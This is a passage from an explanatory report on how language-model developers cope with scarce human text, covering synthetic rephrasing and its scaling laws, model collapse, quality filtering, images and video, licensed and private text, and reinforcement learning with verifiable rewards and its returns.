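The 30 percent figure depends on what is being optimized. Kang and colleagues ignored the computation needed to generate the synthetic text and started from unfiltered web pages, which leave much room for improvement. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted that computation and started from educational web pages. They estimated that the best synthetic share for general text rises from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 operations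 to 32 percent at 10^22. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100 percent within the range they tested, apparently because the generator had trained on good mathematics and code that the web pages lacked.

### Tests with scarce human text

When text is scarce, synthetic text needs to work better than repeating the existing text, which is usually easier than working better than fresh text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford team that studied ensembles, tested this. It again used 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model, whose best loss without synthetic text was 3.55. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, the same reduction that 1.48 times as much original text would have given. More versions seemed unlikely to help.

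Joining generated passages into one long document produced a larger gain from the same number of passages. Placing all the rephrased versions of a document before the original raised the gain to 1.64 times. Splitting a document into pieces and inserting model-written explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. Rephrasing also lowered the estimated loss limit of an ensemble by at least 0.12, while text from a model's own distillation did not lower it.

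The generator here was much stronger than the model being trained. Kim and colleagues argue that this was not the main reason for the gain. Transfer from a stronger model should matter less as the trained model catches up, but the synthetic text helped even more when they made the trained model five times larger.

Yu and Xiong trained models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, and measured how much human text would give the same benchmark scores in a single pass. This table compares their method with repetition:

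| Parameters | Human text available | Data efficiency relative to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 3.4 |

The multiple falls as models grow, even though the amount of text per parameter stays the same. The model with 2 billion parameters averaged 58.6 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.8 percent for a model trained on the same number of tokens of entirely fresh text. The synthetic text produced a much higher score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but fresh text was better on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Rewriting text as questions and answers seems to make knowledge easier to use in an exam without fully replacing the variety of human writing.

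In the strongest test for a frontier developer, the model that rewrites the training text is no better than the model being trained. Roberts and colleagues trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters using 5 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a generator of the same size on the same text, then taught it to follow rewriting instructions using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. These examples contained only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much knowledge. At every model size, the best run that included rewritten text had a lower loss than the best run on human text alone.

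Their scaling law separates the effects of rewriting:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of rewritten tokens, and T is the amount of human text. The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law. E is normally a constant, but here it depends on R because rewriting changes the kind of text the model learns to predict. F is a penalty, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, for repeating human text.

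Rewriting human text with a model reduces the penalty for repeating data by replacing repeated passes with new versions. When the generator and the model being trained each have N parameters, a rewritten token takes 10N operations, with 4N to read the source and write the new version and 6N to train on it. For the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget, the best mix had 71 percent rewritten tokens. That budget was enough for 24 passes over the human text, but the best mix used fewer than 5, and the remaining compute went to generating and training on about 58 billion rewritten tokens.

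Yang and colleagues' method also doesn't use a stronger model to write the text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in total, using only 10 billion tokens of distinct human text. Repeating that text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7 percent on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised accuracy to 50.0 percent, a gain 42 percent as large as the one from using 200 billion tokens of unrepeated human text.

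### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and lost the less common parts of the original distribution, an effect the researchers called model collapse.

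A simple case shows why rare material disappears first. Suppose a collection contains a million sentences, and 100 facts appear in only one sentence each. Even if a model has memorized the collection perfectly, generating a new one of the same size amounts to drawing a million sentences at random, with some drawn more than once and others not at all. The chance of missing a particular sentence is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. After one round, about 37 of the 100 facts are lost, and later rounds cannot recover them.

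| Rounds of replacement | Rare facts remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

A fact that starts in 20 sentences has about a 97 percent chance of surviving all ten rounds. The collection can therefore look normal on common subjects while losing most of its rare facts. Real models do worse because they also make mistakes, which the next model learns.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this process discards the human text in every round, which developers have no reason to do. If each round adds synthetic text to the existing collection instead, all 100 facts remain. They showed that in linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaces old data, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after the first round when data accumulates, because each new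 batch is a smaller share of the total. Their experiments with small language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, followed the same pattern.

Kang and colleagues describe a stronger claim by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that replacing as little as 1 percent of the training data with synthetic text could harm a small model in a single round. Kang and colleagues' own results contradict this as a general rule. Mixtures with rephrased text showed no such harm, and their fitted curves approached a lower loss than those for web text alone. Training on synthetic textbooks partly fit the prediction, since it led to higher loss on many kinds of human writing. Rephrasing is probably safer because each output is based on a real document, so the generator doesn't determine which subjects are covered.

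Later work therefore supports keeping human text and adding synthetic text to it. Yu and Xiong also found it better to keep earlier synthetic text than to train only on the latest batch. For a model with 400 million parameters, their method recovered 79 percent of fresh text's advantage with the earlier synthetic text and 57 percent without it.

This remedy requires developers to know which text people wrote. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit model-written text in their human data. Developers can keep using those archives, but they cannot easily find equally clean text about later events.

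### Larger models and more text

Roberts and colleagues tested whether rephrasing still helps in larger runs by training a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 operations. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote about 32 percent of the training text. The 22-billion-parameter model averaged 0.983 bits per byte on 16 collections of text, compared with 1.061 for an otherwise identical model trained only on human text. This is evidence against the projection by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. Because SmolLM2 is so small, generating the synthetic text added less than 2 percent to the training compute.

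The model also predicted text better than SmolLM2 itself on 10 of the 16 collections, with about a tenth as much training compute. A model trained on generated text can therefore outperform the generator. But the model trained only on human text had already beaten SmolLM2 on six of these collections. About a third of the average improvement from rewriting came from a single collection of computer code. SmolLM2 had been trained on code, which the web pages mostly lacked. On two collections of ordinary web text, rewriting raised the loss very slightly. Much of the gain thus looks like knowledge transfer, which a frontier developer could not get from a weaker generator.

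The larger experiment by Yang and colleagues also gives mixed evidence. With 50 billion tokens of human text and 1 trillion tokens of total training, their method produced 48 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from using about ten times as much human text. On held-out web text, however, it produced only about a sixth of the possible reduction in loss, compared with about half in the smaller experiment. The absolute gain in accuracy was also smaller, at 0.8 points instead of 2.3.

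Adding more specialized synthetic text can also stop helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studies mathematical text that a much larger model generated from web documents. According to Roberts and colleagues, the benefit of this text levels off at about 300 billion tokens, and larger models reach that point with fewer tokens. More varied synthetic text may keep helping for longer. In the *BeyondWeb* experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on such text kept widening its lead over the RedPajama model throughout a run of 1 trillion tokens, while models trained on less varied synthetic text lost part of their lead.

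All of these experiments are much smaller than a frontier run on tens of trillions of tokens, and developers who train at that scale have not published otherwise identical runs without synthetic text. The Chinchilla fits imply that more web text would lower the loss at that scale by at most a few hundredths of a nat, so synthetic text that only substitutes for web text could do no better. A larger gain would have to come from text that teaches something the existing collection covers poorly, as the rewritten code did for the 22-billion-parameter model.

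## Better filtering and sources beyond public web text

Besides repeating or rewriting documents, developers can select them more carefully or look for data outside the public web. Careful selection has produced large gains in small models, but it discards most of the original text. Images and video would add much more data, but in experiments so far they have hardly changed how well models predict text.

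### How a quality filter works

Most public training sets start from the web archive Common Crawl. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned the archive's pages from before 2023 into a pool of 240 trillion tokens and compared filters on samples of it. They kept the training recipe fixed at each model size, so differences in results came from the text.

The first step is to extract the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but using a stricter extraction program instead raised a small model's score from 20.7 to 24.1 on a set of 22 tasks, where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. Simple rules then remove pages that are not in English, are too short or contain repeated text, and another program removes duplicates.

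Finally, a classifier scores the remaining pages. Li and colleagues used a very simple one that looks only at words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half good examples. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with model answers and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Pages that resemble the good examples score high, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth.

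| Step | Share of original documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% |
| Rules on language, length, repetition and similar features | 19.9% |
| Removal of duplicates | 13.7% |
| Classifier, top tenth | 1.4% |

Which texts served as good examples mattered a lot. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on the same tasks when the good examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were the forum posts and instructions. Keeping the top fifth of pages instead of the top tenth lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

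The final collection has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this collection, scored 64 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much training compute. But the collection still contains many duplicates, because the team did not compare every page with every other page. Removing all the near-copies would leave about 1 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the tens of trillions in recent training runs.

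### What better text does to the scaling law

The constants in the Chinchilla law apply to one kind of text, so *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a measure of data quality to the law. In the simplest case, each filtered token counts as q ordinary ones, and the data term becomes B/(qD)^β, which is the same as dividing B by q^β. If q is 3, the refitted Chinchilla constants imply that the data term shrinks by a third, or about 0.01 nats at 15 trillion tokens.

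Training losses on two different collections are not comparable, because some text is easier to predict. Researchers therefore often compare filters by benchmark scores and report a compute multiplier, the factor by which better data reduces the compute needed for a given score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this for BETR, a method that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions. BETR's multiplier was 4.7 compared with lightly cleaned web text and about 2 compared with the DataComp-LM classifier.

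Part of that gain comes from specialization. The version of BETR aimed at ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten, but it scored 44.2 percent on 39 others, behind the DataComp-LM classifier's 46.3 percent. The multiplier also varied between tasks, from 1.8 on one test of common sense to 10.4 on simple science questions.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less unique text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Suppose a pool of 100 trillion tokens contains 10 trillion good ones, each worth three ordinary tokens. The table compares training on the good part with training on the whole pool, using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text.

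| Tokens processed | Value of good text only | Value of whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 234 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 500 trillion | 473 trillion | 452 trillion |
| 1,000 trillion | 491 trillion | 782 trillion |

According to the formula, training on the whole pool works better than training on only the good text once the good text has repeated more than 50 times. The formula ignores overfitting, so in practice this would happen after fewer repetitions.

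Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, demonstrated such a reversal with models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best tenth. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, models given the filtered data were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those given the full set. Beyond about 450 million, when each filtered pair had appeared about 35 times, the full set was better. These models learn by comparing examples with one another, so the switching point may differ for language models.

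Evidence from language models is mixed on whether larger training runs should keep more of the available text. In the BETR experiments, the best share to keep rose from 3 percent at 10^20 operations to 30 percent at 10^23, even when no text was repeated. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend for ordinary quality classifiers after allowing for noise in the results, and suggests that the BETR trend depends on extrapolation.

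Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which text gives the lowest loss when compute is not a constraint. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each filtered version for many epochs. The unfiltered text gave the highest loss at low compute but the lowest at high compute, 3.37 for a model with 1 billion parameters. With a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions.

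Their explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to learn the patterns in bad text separately from those in good text. Even when they added twice as much text with its words in random order as there was original text, a 330-million-parameter model's loss eventually fell below what it reached without the addition. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. False statements that look like good text would be more harmful, but a brief check on a few academic subjects found far more pages supporting the correct answers than contradicting them.

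In this sample, the English filter alone removed 72 percent of the tokens, so much of the text a looser filter would recover is writing in other languages rather than junk.

For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that leaving the data unfiltered would start to beat using the rule-based filter at around 10^30 operations, 250 times Nesov's figure for a leading run in 2026. They extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens and leave out synthetic text, which could delay the crossover by adding good tokens. Frontier developers therefore still have reason to filter, though perhaps less strictly as their compute budgets grow.

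Looser filtering would postpone the shortage only briefly. Even using all the text on the indexed web, instead of a fifth of it, would delay the shortage by less than two years if demand kept growing at its historical rate.

### How much past progress came from data

In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separated the effects of better data from those of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public training recipe, which specifies the network's design and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had linked to) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

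At the largest budget, models trained on the 2025 data matched the score of those trained on the 2019 data with 12.0 times less compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave a smaller gain of 3.7 times. Updating both the data and the recipe gave a gain of about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

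Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. Many advances in model design let researchers train much larger models without the run failing or exhausting memory, and those benefits don't appear at 10^19 operations. Small models also have little spare capacity, so they probably benefit more from clean data than large ones do. The benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, favor some datasets over others. The Pile, a 2020 collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests hardly covered those subjects.

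The AI researcher Beren Millidge had made a similar argument in 2025. Forecasters often call any AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress." Millidge argued that much of it comes from better data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge based the argument on experience in the field and gave no detailed measurements.

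Patel and Han's results point in the same direction but cover a narrower kind of data. Most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, whereas Millidge also meant synthetic text and the questions and worked answers that developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write. Developers can select only so much good text from a fixed stock of pages, but they can keep commissioning new material for as long as they can afford it. However, Millidge compares training on such material to coaching a child for an exam. If the comparison is right, benchmark scores exaggerate how much models have improved at everything else.

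### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, together about three times the text on the indexed web. They concluded that this was not enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* similarly estimates that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training.

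These totals depend on how finely a developer divides each image into tokens. In one study, the same model received up to 1,536 tokens per image in some tests and 512 in others. The size of a data source is also a poor guide to its usefulness. One forecast cited by Villalobos and colleagues put new genetic data at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. At four bytes per token, even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the usable stock of human text, but a model is unlikely to learn much about writing or history from DNA sequences.

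Images and video could help with the shortage of text if training on them made a model better at predicting text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video very slightly improved perplexity on held-out web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every mixture was slightly worse than text alone. Doubling the training data in this way therefore did almost nothing to improve text prediction, although training on text did help with image generation.

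*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small benefit from adding images to the training data. The researchers trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. With the largest share of images, the compute used on ordinary text to reach a given loss fell by about 10 percent, but total compute rose by 17 percent.

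In *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested whether the images were responsible for the saving. They trained pairs of models on identical text, including the captions, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. On average, the models trained with blanks had 0.006 percent lower loss on ordinary text. The earlier saving therefore probably came from the captions and other text around the images.

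Some of what the models learned from images carried over to text. The largest models trained on real images were better at tasks such as following a route described in words, though average scores on general language tests hardly changed. The advantage in predicting captions also grew with compute, from about 3 percent to 8 percent.

These models used at most 3 billion parameters per token and were trained with plenty of fresh text. Images might be more useful when text has to be repeated. Sedova and colleagues found that adding plentiful English data let a model train on scarce German data for more repetitions before overfitting, and images could conceivably allow more repetition of text in the same way. Speech is simpler because a developer can transcribe it and train on the transcripts.

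### Licensed and private text

Publishers' archives and books are small compared with the web. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, adding 1 trillion tokens to a training set of 15 trillion would lower the loss by less than 0.001 nats if the new text were like the old. Licensed text is therefore worth buying mainly for subjects that the web covers poorly.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that adding text from reputable sources doesn't always improve a dataset. They replaced a third of several web datasets with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange. The score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for a lightly filtered dataset but fell from 31.1 to 29.5 for their best one. The test had few questions on code or mathematics, where they expect specialized sources to help. The experiment also used a small model with ample web text, so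 it doesn't show how useful such sources would be to a developer who had run out of web text.

Private text is far more plentiful, but much of it consists of short messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, with posts averaging 60 tokens and comments 26. An average web page has about 1,750. Short messages contain few long explanations or arguments, so the token count probably overstates their value for training, even apart from the privacy and legal problems.

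### Records of people and agents using software

Chatbots and software agents are a newer source of data. According to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Most of that is ordinary synthetic text. The new information comes from users' requests and corrections, and from the results when someone runs the code or follows the advice.

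Developers also collect recordings of people working in browsers and other programs. These recordings contain steps that people rarely write down, such as which button they pressed after an error message. A model can learn to operate software from them, but this doesn't show that they improve its general language ability. Millidge also describes detailed copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb in which models can practice.

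Tong and colleagues experimented with similar data, recordings of robots moving around with each movement written as text. Models predicted what the robot would see next almost as well when these recordings made up 1 percent of the training data as when they made up much more. Adding ordinary video helped more than adding the same amount of robot data. If software use follows the same pattern, a modest number of recordings could teach a well-trained model the format of the task, and collecting many more would help little.

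## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The developer supplies the problems and the checking program, and the model produces the text it learns from. This stage comes after pre-training and at first took little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75 percent of pre-training compute for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its o3 model as for the earlier o1.

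### One training step

Suppose a model must find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. It makes eight separate attempts and writes out its reasoning each time. In two of them, it notices that 7 and 2 leave the same remainder, that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and that the hundredth is therefore 1. The other six attempts contain mistakes and end with a wrong answer. A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 1, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

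The training program then compares the attempts with one another. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), each attempt gets a score, its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, in proportion to these scores. It also limits how much one step can change the model. Afterward, the model is slightly more likely to look for a repeating cycle on similar problems. The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

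In practice, each training step uses many problems. Khatri and colleagues used 48 per step, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. They checked mathematical answers with algebra software and programming answers by running the code.

RLVR therefore needs tasks and checkers instead of documents. A problem and its answer may take fewer than 100 tokens, while 16 attempts at it can total more than 200,000. The only outside information in that text is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. By comparison, 14,000 tokens of human text contain about 40,000 bits that a model with a loss of 2 nats per token could not predict. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

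### Why tasks can run short

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most, are therefore the least likely to affect training. The useful problems are those the model solves some of the time, so it needs harder ones as it improves.

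In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent. Accuracy on new problems leveled off at about 72 percent after five passes, although the model kept improving on the training problems.

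Reusing problems is less harmful than reusing text. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem 25 times worked about as well as using a larger set fewer times, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. One likely reason that reusing problems does less harm is that the model writes new attempts on each pass, so it does not train on the same text again. Khatri and colleagues also made several passes over their 53,000 problems, and they got a better final result when they permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time.

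Training a model on many mathematics problems does not necessarily improve it at other tasks. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, mathematical training hardly improved programming or science scores and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse.

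Many kinds of useful work also lack an easy, reliable check. A program can test whether code runs correctly, but it can't easily measure whether a business plan is sound or a history essay is insightful. Even in mathematics, writing problems that challenge a leading model takes expertise, and someone has to verify the stored answers. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof checker can verify a solution that nobody knew in advance. For other subjects, developers can pay experts to write tasks.

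### The S-shaped curve

Pre-training laws predict loss, but developers usually judge RLVR by the share of problems a model solves. Khatri and colleagues describe how this share grows with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average success rate on problems held out of training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises around that point. The table shows an invented example with a starting score of 25 percent, a ceiling of 65 percent, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.)

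| Reinforcement learning compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 400 GPU-hours | 28.6% |
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 45.0% |
| 40,000 GPU-hours | 61.4% |
| 400,000 GPU-hours | 64.6% |

A tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top. A more efficient method reaches the ceiling, A, with less compute but does not raise it.

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed the speed of learning. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The curve gave a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the actual score leveled off near 65.

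They also tried a power law, R = A − D/C^B, in which each doubling of compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling A. Fitted to the same run without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100 percent. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the prediction to 74 percent. The two formulas become nearly identical at high compute, but the S-curve also allows for slow early progress followed by a faster middle phase, so it can be fitted to more of the early data.

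The ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model reason for longer also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress.

Tan and colleagues studied model size more closely by training 63 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that the error rate L falls as a power law, whose exponent depends on the number of parameters N:

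log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k rises with model size toward a limit, K_max, and the improvement became noticeably smaller above 32 billion parameters. Unlike the S-curve, this law has no ceiling below a perfect score. Both can fit the same moderate range of compute, so it is hard to tell from a short run where progress will stop. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. When they extended training to 350 steps, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while a run that included programming bent toward a ceiling.

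### How pre-training affects the returns

If text runs short, a developer might move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study that choice in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RLVR on chess puzzles.

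The loss after pre-training predicted the score after reinforcement learning very closely. Over the tested range, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly constant number of points, and models pre-trained on more tokens gained more points per increase. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same dependence on pre-training.

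These results support spending more on reinforcement learning as budgets grow, but they suggest that reinforcement learning would achieve less if text were scarce. The chess and language models were small and had plenty of fresh data. For a model of a given size, more tokens also meant more training compute, so the experiments do not show whether repeated or synthetic text would prepare a model for RLVR just as well.

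### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord based an estimate on charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, letting o1 use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this, since the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

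Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Training compute increased roughly 100-fold between successive GPT generations. Earlier estimates suggest that matching the benefit of such an increase takes about 1,000 times as much compute when the model is answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does (six instead of three), a similar improvement would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

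The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that developers might manage one more tenfold increase that adds little to the total, after which further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning when models are used.

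Some readers objected that the public comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's successive models may also differ in their pre-training and in how the company tested them. Others replied that a developer can have a model reason at great length, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model on them. Part of the cost of long reasoning is then paid only once, during training.

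The estimate is also limited to the methods OpenAI used at the time, and Khatri and colleagues found that a better method or a larger model can greatly change the returns. The factor of 10,000 is therefore reasonable evidence that simply extending the o1 and o3 methods was inefficient. The factor of 1,000,000 is much less certain because it multiplies two rough conversions and treats improvement on a few benchmarks as equivalent to a new GPT generation. Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so later models don't provide a clean test of either figure.

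### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In this invented example, training makes a model much better at one problem and unable to solve another:

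| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RLVR did better at pass@1, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Its advantage did not come mainly from lucky guesses. The researchers manually checked 25 very hard questions that one base model had answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

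Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they tested only two problems. They concluded that RLVR had not introduced fundamentally new reasoning. In contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised the score at every number of attempts. The researchers left open whether much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, would change the result.

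Liu and colleagues (2025) tested longer training in *ProRL*. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that long training matters most in areas the base model knows poorly, because the model needs time to adapt to them.

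Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's answers to that question. The base model may still use some of these strategies occasionally, since a strategy it uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 percent of the time.

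Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. The losses occur because further training on problems the model already sometimes solves can make its answers less varied. This training cannot raise pass@256, since a problem the model solves once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved at least once in 256.

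Training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so this training used a version that makes every failed attempt less likely. A more refined method, which gives these problems the most weight, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7. The gain was three more problems out of 30, and on two larger benchmarks the method did little more than prevent a decline.

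Shen and colleagues could examine this more directly in chess by estimating the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

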